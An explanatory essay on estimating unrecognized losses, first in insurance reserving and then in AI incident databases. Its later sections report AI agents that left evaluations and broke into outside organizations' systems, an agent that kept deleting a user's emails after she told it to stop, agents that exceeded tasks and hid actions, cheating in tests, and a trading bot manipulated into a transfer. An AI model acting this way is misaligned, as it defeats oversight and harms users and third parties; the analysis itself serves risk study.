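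The working party accepts that nobody could identify every future outcome for most kinds of insurance. In its 2011 guidance, Lloyd's said more bluntly that assigning realistic probabilities and costs to such events would be almost impossible, and that no list could cover all possible outcomes. Its examples included nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame, genetically modified crops, wider liability for company directors and a tsunami hitting Florida. It didn't mention sexual abuse, although its heading "political intervention" is broad enough to include a law that revives old claims.

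A broad heading can sometimes cover a cause nobody has thought of. The third row of B's table doesn't name the dust, but it includes it because the row covers every substance in the factories. The 2% is hard to estimate because B's staff have no particular substance to investigate. They would need to know how often substances that everyone considers safe turn out to be harmful. If they had written 10%, the total would have been 18.5 million instead of 6.5 million.

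### Counting past causes

Lloyd's suggested looking back over 30 or 40 years at latent losses such as asbestos, pollution, infected blood products and Agent Orange. The actuary counts how many of these losses appeared and works out how much each added to reserves.

A reserve has to include losses already incurred from causes that may stay hidden for much longer than a year. Suppose four new classes of claim appeared in 40 years, and each added 15% to an insurer's reserves when it emerged. If each cause is at work for 20 years before anyone recognizes it, about two are at work at any time (0.1 a year × 20 years). If their losses build up evenly, they are on average halfway to the full 15%, so the expected hidden loss is 2 × 7.5%, or 15% of reserves. An actuary who instead multiplied 4/40 by 15% would add only 1.5%, a tenth as much, because that calculation covers only the new classes expected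 to emerge next year.

The count is also uncertain. The seven types of claim in the Latent Claims Working Party's 1990 survey became a serious problem for insurers over roughly twenty years, or about one every three years. Even if that period was typical and new types arrive at random, seven is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about one every seven years to one every seventeen months. Treating asbestos injuries and asbestos in buildings as one cause would reduce the count to six. The working party also chose to study latent claims when there were many of them, so the rate may be too high for other decades.

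The cost of these events varies far more than their number. The average cost for a list ranging from vibration white finger to asbestos depends mostly on whether asbestos is included. Lloyd's also warned that past events may be a poor guide to future ones.

Still, this method uses information that B's triangle lacks. It can't distinguish A from B, but it could give both a figure that is about right on average across the industry.

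### The Good–Turing rule

Statisticians have a general method for estimating how much of something a sample has missed. The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type that hasn't appeared yet:

probability of a new type = number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose an insurer sorts 200 claims by cause and finds ten causes that produced one claim each. The rule gives a 5% chance (10 ÷ 200) that the next claim will have a cause not found among the 200.

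To see why this works, imagine removing one claim at a time and checking whether its cause appears among the other 199. For the ten one-off claims it doesn't. So if each of the 200 claims had been the last to arrive, it would have been a surprise in 5% of cases. In symbols, let q(i) be the share of all claims that come from cause i. After n claims, the expected share belonging to causes not yet seen is

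the sum over all causes of q(i) × (1 − q(i))ⁿ

and the average value of the Good–Turing estimate is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by less than 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 claims. Chance causes more error than this. If the sample had happened to contain seven or thirteen one-off causes, the estimate would have been 3.5% or 6.5%. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, works out how large the mean squared error can get for any number of observations and types.

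Actuaries don't appear to use the rule for reserving. It isn't among the six approaches that Dreksler and colleagues list, and Skorski's paper is in statistics and information theory. Caution is warranted because the rule treats the 200 claims and the next one as independent draws from the same mix of causes, but latent claims tend to arrive together after a discovery or a change in the law. For example, a sample taken before the surge in UK white finger claims would have been a poor guide to the claims that followed.

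The estimate also depends on how the insurer sorts its claims. If it records every injury as "injury", no cause appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. The estimate rises to 100% if the insurer describes accidents in so much detail that each claim has its own cause. A worker's dust disease wouldn't count as a new cause if it was recorded as bronchitis.

Even a perfect estimate would give only a frequency, so an actuary would need a separate estimate of cost. If the insurer expects another 1,000 claims, the rule gives an estimate of about 50 with causes not found among the first 200. If these are odd accidents at 20,000 each, they will cost 1 million in total. If one of them is the first of 2,000 dust claims at 400,000 each, those claims will eventually cost 800 million before deductibles and limits. Causes that have each produced one claim provide little information about a cause that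 will produce thousands.

### An arbitrary number or zero

Dreksler and colleagues report that insurance professionals disagreed about whether to allow for ENID. The objection to an allowance is understandable, because a load calculated from an unsupported cut-off, or from a probability someone proposed in a meeting, can look like a measurement once it is in the accounts. Two competent actuaries could give the same insurer very different figures, and nobody could show for decades which was closer.

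Kirk and Krvavych reply that an allowance shouldn't be left out because it is difficult to estimate. They also claim that most past reserving problems came from events not in the data, citing Lloyd's in the late 1980s and 1990s. Only about half of the shortfall in US reserves for 2000 came from asbestos and pollution, and insurers already knew about both, so the US figures support a weaker claim.

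The better argument for an allowance is that leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is too low on average if unfavourable surprises outweigh favourable ones. They probably do in liability insurance, because a favourable ruling can at most eliminate the claims an insurer expects, while a new cause can multiply them.

But this doesn't justify every positive number. If the true expected cost of hidden causes is 4 million, an allowance of 3 million or 6 million is closer than zero, while an allowance of 16 million is further away. As an estimate, any allowance more than twice the true expected cost is less accurate than zero. A small allowance can also do harm if directors see a line for "events not in data" and assume it covers a future loss on the scale of asbestos.

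For hidden causes, scenarios and past frequencies are a better basis for the allowance than a lognormal curve, even though their probabilities are rough. A claims manager can challenge a 2% chance that some factory substance proves harmful, and can compare it with how often this has happened before. A 1.2% load from a lognormal curve is harder to challenge, and evidence about factory substances wouldn't change it. The curve is more suitable for rare but familiar losses.

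### What capital has to cover

Even a correct allowance won't cover the full loss if it happens. With a 10% chance of a hidden 160 million loss, B should reserve 220.8 million. If the dust claims then arrive, B needs 364.8 million and is 144 million short. If ten insurers each face the same independent chance, their allowances add up to 160 million, which is the expected cost for the group. But nine of them may have no such loss and no duty to help the tenth. B's extra 144 million has to come from reinsurance or capital.

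European actuaries preparing for Solvency II noted that most insurers already held capital for events not in the data. Solvency II moved the average cost of these events into the reserve and left capital to absorb the variation around it. However, the data used in capital models can also omit such events. The PRA warns insurers not to assume that historical data alone will reflect every quantifiable risk unless they have shown, for instance with stress tests, that the data capture the full range of future events.

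The PRA's example is a liability catastrophe, an event that leads to claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 policies, each with a 1% chance of a 10 million loss. The expected total loss is 10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is also about 10 million. If one hidden cause would trigger all 100 losses together, the expected total is still 10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing 1 billion, and the standard deviation is about 100 million. A few quiet years of data would look much the same in both cases.

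A capital standard can also exclude very rare events. Lloyd's linked its suggested cut-off to capital set at a 1-in-200 level, and Solvency II measures how the balance sheet could change over one year. If the chance of discovering a disaster like the dust in any year is 1 in 300, an insurer with no other risks could meet a 1-in-200 standard without holding any capital for it. Another weakness, which Dreksler and colleagues describe as a "double whammy", is that the reserve is an input to the capital calculation, so an error in the reserve can make the capital wrong too.

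### Changing what the policy covers

An insurer can also reduce its exposure to unknown losses through the terms of its policies. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of travel insurance, where an insurer needs an allowance for disruption from volcanic ash only if its policies cover it. An insurer can exclude volcanic ash or asbestos by name, but an exclusion for every unrecognized cause would be hard to define and would remove much of the reason for buying liability cover. An exclusion written after a cause is discovered also doesn't apply to occurrence policies already sold.

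Claims-made terms don't require anyone to name the cause. Suppose B had sold its factory cover on a claims-made basis, with the same deductible of 40 million and limit of 300 million a year, and that the policies covered injuries from earlier exposure. Under the central assumptions of the exposure model, workers bring 320 million of dust claims in year 5, all of which fall on the year 5 policy. The factories pay 40 million and B pays 280 million. B then excludes the dust from year 6 onwards, so it pays none of the remaining 480 million of claims.

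| Cover | B pays | Factories pay |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 640 million | 160 million |
| Claims-made, dust excluded from year 6 | 280 million | 520 million |

B pays more in year 5 than it would have under occurrence cover, because only one deductible applies, but it pays far less in total. At the end of year 4, it owes nothing on the older policies for dust claims that nobody has made yet, so its IBNR reserve for those years isn't too low. The workers are just as ill in both cases, but claims-made cover moves most of the cost to the factories, and if they can't pay 520 million, the workers bear some of it.

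Courts and legislatures can undo these protections. The 2011 Lloyd's list of possible events included the loss of claims-made wordings, the removal of specific exclusions and rulings that ignore policy conditions "for the greater good". An insurer that relies on its contract terms may still need an allowance for the chance that they are overridden.

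## Projecting AI risk from recorded incidents

Public databases of AI incidents are the closest equivalent to a run-off triangle for harm caused by AI systems. A forecaster who extrapolates from their counts relies, as an actuary does, on new harms resembling recorded ones. The databases are also less complete than an insurer's records. Policyholders report losses to get paid, but people harmed by AI systems often have no such reason to report, and few laws require companies to report the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found such laws only in the European Union, California and New York, and all of them are narrow.

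### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. Its 5,866 submissions include 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Editors group the articles into incidents, meaning alleged harms or near harms that involve an AI system. The database listed 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. By mid-November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. The total is high partly because the monitor can count an event more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so it may record a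 follow-up story a month later as a new incident. It also picks up stories about general trends. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), for example, describes a type of attack rather than a single event.

Before an incident reaches either database, someone has to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system failed, and record and report the incident. The report then has to be picked up and accepted as within the database's scope. If half the cases reaching each of these six stages got through, 1.6% would end up in the database (0.5⁶). Mengesha and colleagues think sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to get through. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalizes some postcodes in a country with little press coverage probably wouldn't appear.

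Other researchers describe the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a distinct event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built from news reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Stricter inclusion rules make a database cleaner but can remove the cases that are hardest to recognize. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted a news report as an incident only if it identified an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. These requirements help match reports of the same event, but if nobody has realized that an AI system is causing a harm, no report will name the system and the harm will not be counted.

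Editors' search choices also affect how many incidents are recorded. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that AIID added many entries from Kosovo between May and July 2026 because he had searched for older cases there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. AIID added 148 entries in those three months, 37% more than the 108 he reported for November 2025 to January 2026, but these figures do not show whether harm rose.

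### Why a count doesn't measure risk

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose a database gains 100 entries in one year and 200 in the next. The invented figures below show four ways this could happen.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 billion | 10 | 1% | 100 |
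| Second year, wider use | 2 billion | 10 | 1% | 200 |
| Second year, more dangerous systems | 1 billion | 20 | 1% | 200 |
| Second year, better reporting | 1 billion | 10 | 2% | 200 |
| Second year, safer systems but much wider use | 4 billion | 5 | 1% | 200 |

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with an example from the press. An AIID blog post stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* referred to the post as a study in the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

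One proposal is to borrow from public health, where officials had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts would place each type of AI incident in one of six phases, using incident counts as one source of evidence.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a low rate per use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
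| Endemic, unmitigated | A high and steady rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate, with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, with little harm |

The first phase includes both harms that have never happened and harms that nobody has noticed. Abraham and colleagues make this point and warn against reading that phase as proof of safety.

### A test on self-driving cars

California gives researchers a rare chance to check a news-based record. Companies that test self-driving cars on its roads must report each collision within ten days and the number of miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles.

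Monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated (0.12). AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month and none in 54% of months, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers then used fixed rules to assign each month to a phase, once from each record. The two phases agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

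(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Some of this mismatch comes from the comparison itself. The AIID entries included Teslas with a human supervising and a few incidents outside California, so the two records covered different events. The rules also put any month without an entry into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, even years after the first crash. The paper describes the overlap as 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74. The two records might have agreed better if they had covered more similar events, but a few news stories a month would probably still have been a poor substitute for compulsory reports.

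From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The researchers take this as a sign that wider use, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents, but the decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

They also argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the entries than an algorithm can. From the reports, they identified when Waymo's cars first appeared in California and when its competitor Cruise expanded there and later withdrew. Their claim is plausible, but they had already seen the state's data, so this wasn't a blind test of expert judgement.

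### Estimating use and harm separately

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate the amount of use and harm separately and grade each estimate by the evidence for it.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources |
| 3 | A range from experts |
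| 4 | No estimate, because experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

In their main example, they asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States raised the subject. They found no direct measurement, so they combined survey data, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
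| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The entries suggest a much steeper rise than the estimates do. Many entries were duplicates or general stories, and one AIID entry could represent thousands of conversations. The estimates suggest that more people received bad responses in 2025, but that each conversation was less likely to include one.

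That second conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's published tests, which the researchers used to assume that ChatGPT gave bad responses 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. They applied the same percentages to every other chatbot. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true percentages may have been lower throughout. Other companies' chatbots may also have improved more slowly. After allowing for rough margins of error, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 32% probability that the trends were too uncertain to classify.

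The method also needs someone to specify the harm before incidents are counted. Mengesha and colleagues accept that it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

### The triangle applied to AI

An actuary's terms translate fairly well into these records.

| Insurance | AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Accident year | The year in which a company deployed a system |
| Development | The delay until incidents reach the database |
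| Calendar-year effect | A new capability or use that changes the risk of every system at once |
| Exposure | Miles driven, conversations held or tasks completed |
| Unrecognized cause | A kind of harm with no entries |

The first row is the loosest match because an accident year contains losses that have already happened, while a system deployed in 2024 can cause new harm in 2026. Estimating only unreported harm requires grouping incidents by the date they happened.

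Late reports are common. Among the first 119 dated entries in AIID's batch for May to July 2026, 47 describe events from before 2026, and one has a date in 2020. These resemble ordinary IBNR, and a forecaster can estimate them from past delays. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the delays for self-driving cars, in which the share of incidents reported within d days is

Φ((ln d − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)

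On this curve, 59% of incidents are recorded within 30 days and 88% within a year. If the database contains 10 incidents from a day 30 days ago, the estimate of the true number is 10 ÷ 0.59, or about 17. The curve is less reliable for long delays, since its mean delay is about 490 days and the average delay in the data is 170 days.

Here "true number" means the number of incidents that will eventually reach the news. The correction doesn't add incidents that no journalist will ever cover, and it can't produce an estimate above zero for a kind of harm with no entries, because 0 ÷ 0.59 is 0. As with insurers A and B, two worlds can have identical databases even if a harm is spreading unnoticed in only one of them.

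An update that let existing chatbots make payments for their users would create a calendar-year effect. Chatbots deployed in 2024 and in 2026 would gain the same new way of causing harm on the same day, and delays measured before the update would contain no information about that harm.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had entered outside organizations' systems without authorization. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human supervision. The AI Incident Database lists a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Incident 1604. Other entries cover similar events at Anthropic, and one covers unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

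A forecaster working from recent entries would have had little reason to project that an agent would leave a test and break into another organization. In the same AIID batch, Atherton put nine lower-numbered entries in the group for agents and cybersecurity. One agent reportedly tried to delete a user's emails after she had told it to stop. Someone tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in tokens. In several other cases, criminals reportedly used AI for phishing or extortion. A forecaster who extended these counts would have predicted more incidents like these, but none of the nine involved an agent breaking out of a test and into another organization. Earlier batches may contain a closer match, but one or two cases wouldn't have been enough to estimate how often it would happen.

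Evaluations offered better clues. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a risk report covering February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something. The catalogue has since grown and its entries aren't dated, so some may come from after the summer. But 21 of the 44 come from documents that Anthropic published alongside three of its models. One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026 and that it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own.

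Before the disclosures, a careful reader could have known that some agents went beyond their instructions and that at least one model could break into well-defended software. The reader could have inferred from this that an agent might leave a test, particularly one connected to the internet, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The evaluations also did not show how often such behavior occurred. The catalogue's compilers found more than 100 cases of cheating in their own tests and included the 18 they thought most interesting.

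Lawmakers had already identified loss of control as a general category. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires a handful of developers to report such events. Written scenarios could have been more specific. *Dark Speculation*, published in November 2025, proposes that analysts write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and then estimate the losses, but its main example is an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon, not a loss of control.

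The 2026 incidents therefore didn't come from a strictly unrecognized cause. They were more like the dust claims just after the medical study and before the first worker sued, when an exposure model could already have produced an estimate. For the 2026 incidents, the model would have multiplied the number of test runs in which an agent had some route to the internet by the chance that the agent would use it to attack a real system. Only developers could have counted those runs.

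Once the first cases were public, more entries followed, including one about a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare system. The OECD monitor has an entry dated September 14 that combines several agent incidents and lists them under Israel. The two databases therefore give quite different counts for much the same events. Neither count shows what will happen next, because developers may have secured their tests, or newer agents may be better at escaping them.

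### Where the analogy weakens

AI systems change much faster than car accidents. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which would make the tasks eight times longer after a year. An actuary who averages three or five years of development factors assumes that those years resemble the next one, but even last year's AI incidents may come from agents that could do much less. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past incidents to assess new products, suggests asking which conditions made a failure possible and whether the new product shares them. Answering those questions requires judgement about each case, which an average cannot replace.

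The possible loss is also harder to bound. Insurer B's policies limited its dust claims to 300 million a year, however many workers fell ill, but no such limit applies to the total harm an AI system can cause to the public. Losses may also arrive together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of businesses.

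Many harms never lead to a claim or have a price put on them. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may not know it was bad, and may never tell anyone. Even when an incident reaches a database, its cost is often missing. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyse 1,498 incidents that the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates for ten types of harm. The ratings are ordinal, so they can be used to rank harms but not added up to a total loss. *Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings. If a filing hadn't disclosed the relevant risk, it was impossible to tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left out the cost.

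The worst outcomes may leave no usable record. A government might keep a terrorism case secret, and a company might not notice what its AI agents did. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who consults a database will find no such disaster in it, however likely one was.

Developers can run a new AI system thousands of times before they release it, whereas nobody could have run a thousand factories in advance to see whether the dust was harmful. Such tests may give forecasters evidence of a failure before it harms anyone, provided that the testers set up the right conditions and keep the system contained.

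### What incident records can do

Incident records are still useful for familiar harms. If a database captures 1% of scams in both 2025 and 2026 and its scam entries double, scams have doubled too. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods instead of estimating totals. The comparison fails if the share captured changes, for example because journalists lose interest. The confirmed cases also set a minimum for the true amount of harm.

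Incident records can also show when a forecast was wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends using incident data both as an input to risk models and for back-testing them. It warns that sources often disagree widely about how much damage an incident caused, so a back-test might reject a good model because the recorded damage was wrong.

Incident counts can provide an early warning too, especially when adjusted. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents and found that the raw number surged in 2023. After they adjusted for media attention and the spread of deepfake software, the rise began in March 2022. They measured the software's spread by how many people had bookmarked it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is only a rough guide to how much it was used. They found the earlier date in hindsight, so it's unclear whether anyone could have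 spotted the rise at the time.

Near misses may be more informative than actual harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. Suppose a company's AI system completes a million tasks and fails in 5,000 of them. Staff catch all but 10 of the failures in time. Then

harm per task = 0.5% × 0.2% = 0.001%

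A public database might list a few of the 10 harms. The company's own log would show that harm could rise 500-fold if the company removed the staff who check the results. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting such events, but AI has none of the same standard.

The same paper gives a way to judge how far a bias in the records could explain a pattern. Suppose harm appears to be twice as common with highly automated systems as with others, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. Then

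E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 = 3.4

A hidden factor could account for the whole difference only if it made both high automation and recorded harm at least 3.4 times as likely. If reporters cover automated systems ten times as often as other systems, the pattern may mean very little.

All of this supports the claim that incident counts are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the missing risk is large. A database could have no entries for some kind of harm because the harm is common but unnoticed, or because it has never happened. Some losses that insurers feared stayed small, as with Agent Orange, and a forecaster who adds a large amount for every unknown could be further from the truth than one who adds nothing. Forecasters have to base the size of the allowance on evidence about the systems themselves, such as what they can do, who uses them and how they behave in tests.

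### How insurers price AI without a loss history

Insurers already face this problem with the policies they sell. Trout and colleagues say most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it falls under cyber, professional or general liability policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. In surveys they cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

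Insurers can respond by excluding AI losses from their policies. For 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard US policy wording, introduced two optional endorsements for general liability policies, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of them as excluding losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that some insurers are withdrawing cover while others sell it specifically for AI errors. These findings are based on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what a policy pays.

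Unlike an asbestos exclusion, these exclusions name a technology rather than a type of harm, so insurers can use them to exclude AI losses that nobody has thought of yet. But like a switch to claims-made cover, they only move those losses to policyholders or the people harmed, and they may not apply to AI systems that aren't generative.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses cyber claims and other outside losses to estimate how much an AI failure might cost, but not how often one will happen. An insurer needs both to set a price. If a typical loss is $2 million, the expected cost per customer is $2,000 a year when one customer in 1,000 has a loss each year, and $40,000 when one in 50 does. For disasters that affect many customers at once, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says there is no alternative to borrowing from cases such as cloud outages and attacks on widely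 used software. Those cases are reasonable models for an AI service that stops working, but less suitable for an agent that keeps working and does something harmful.

Trout and colleagues would also use test results to set the price. An insurer could require performance evaluations and red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system fail, and charge less for systems that do well. Test results can distinguish between two customers who have never had a loss, which past claims couldn't do for insurers A and B. But an insurer still has to work out how much a better score reduces expected losses, which eventually requires loss data. Red teams also tend to find only the failures they look for. Losses can also occur during the kind of evaluation insurers might require, as they did in the agent incidents of 2026.

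Trout and colleagues propose a shared industry database of losses that combines public incidents with policyholders' private records. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up an anonymous, voluntary reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in this market, but there is a good precedent for pooling data. According to their report, pooled malpractice claims helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. Shared AI data would give insurers better estimates of familiar failures, although the data would age quickly. Insurers would learn of a new kind of failure only after someone had recognized and reported a case, but reports of near misses would allow them to learn of it before anyone made a claim.
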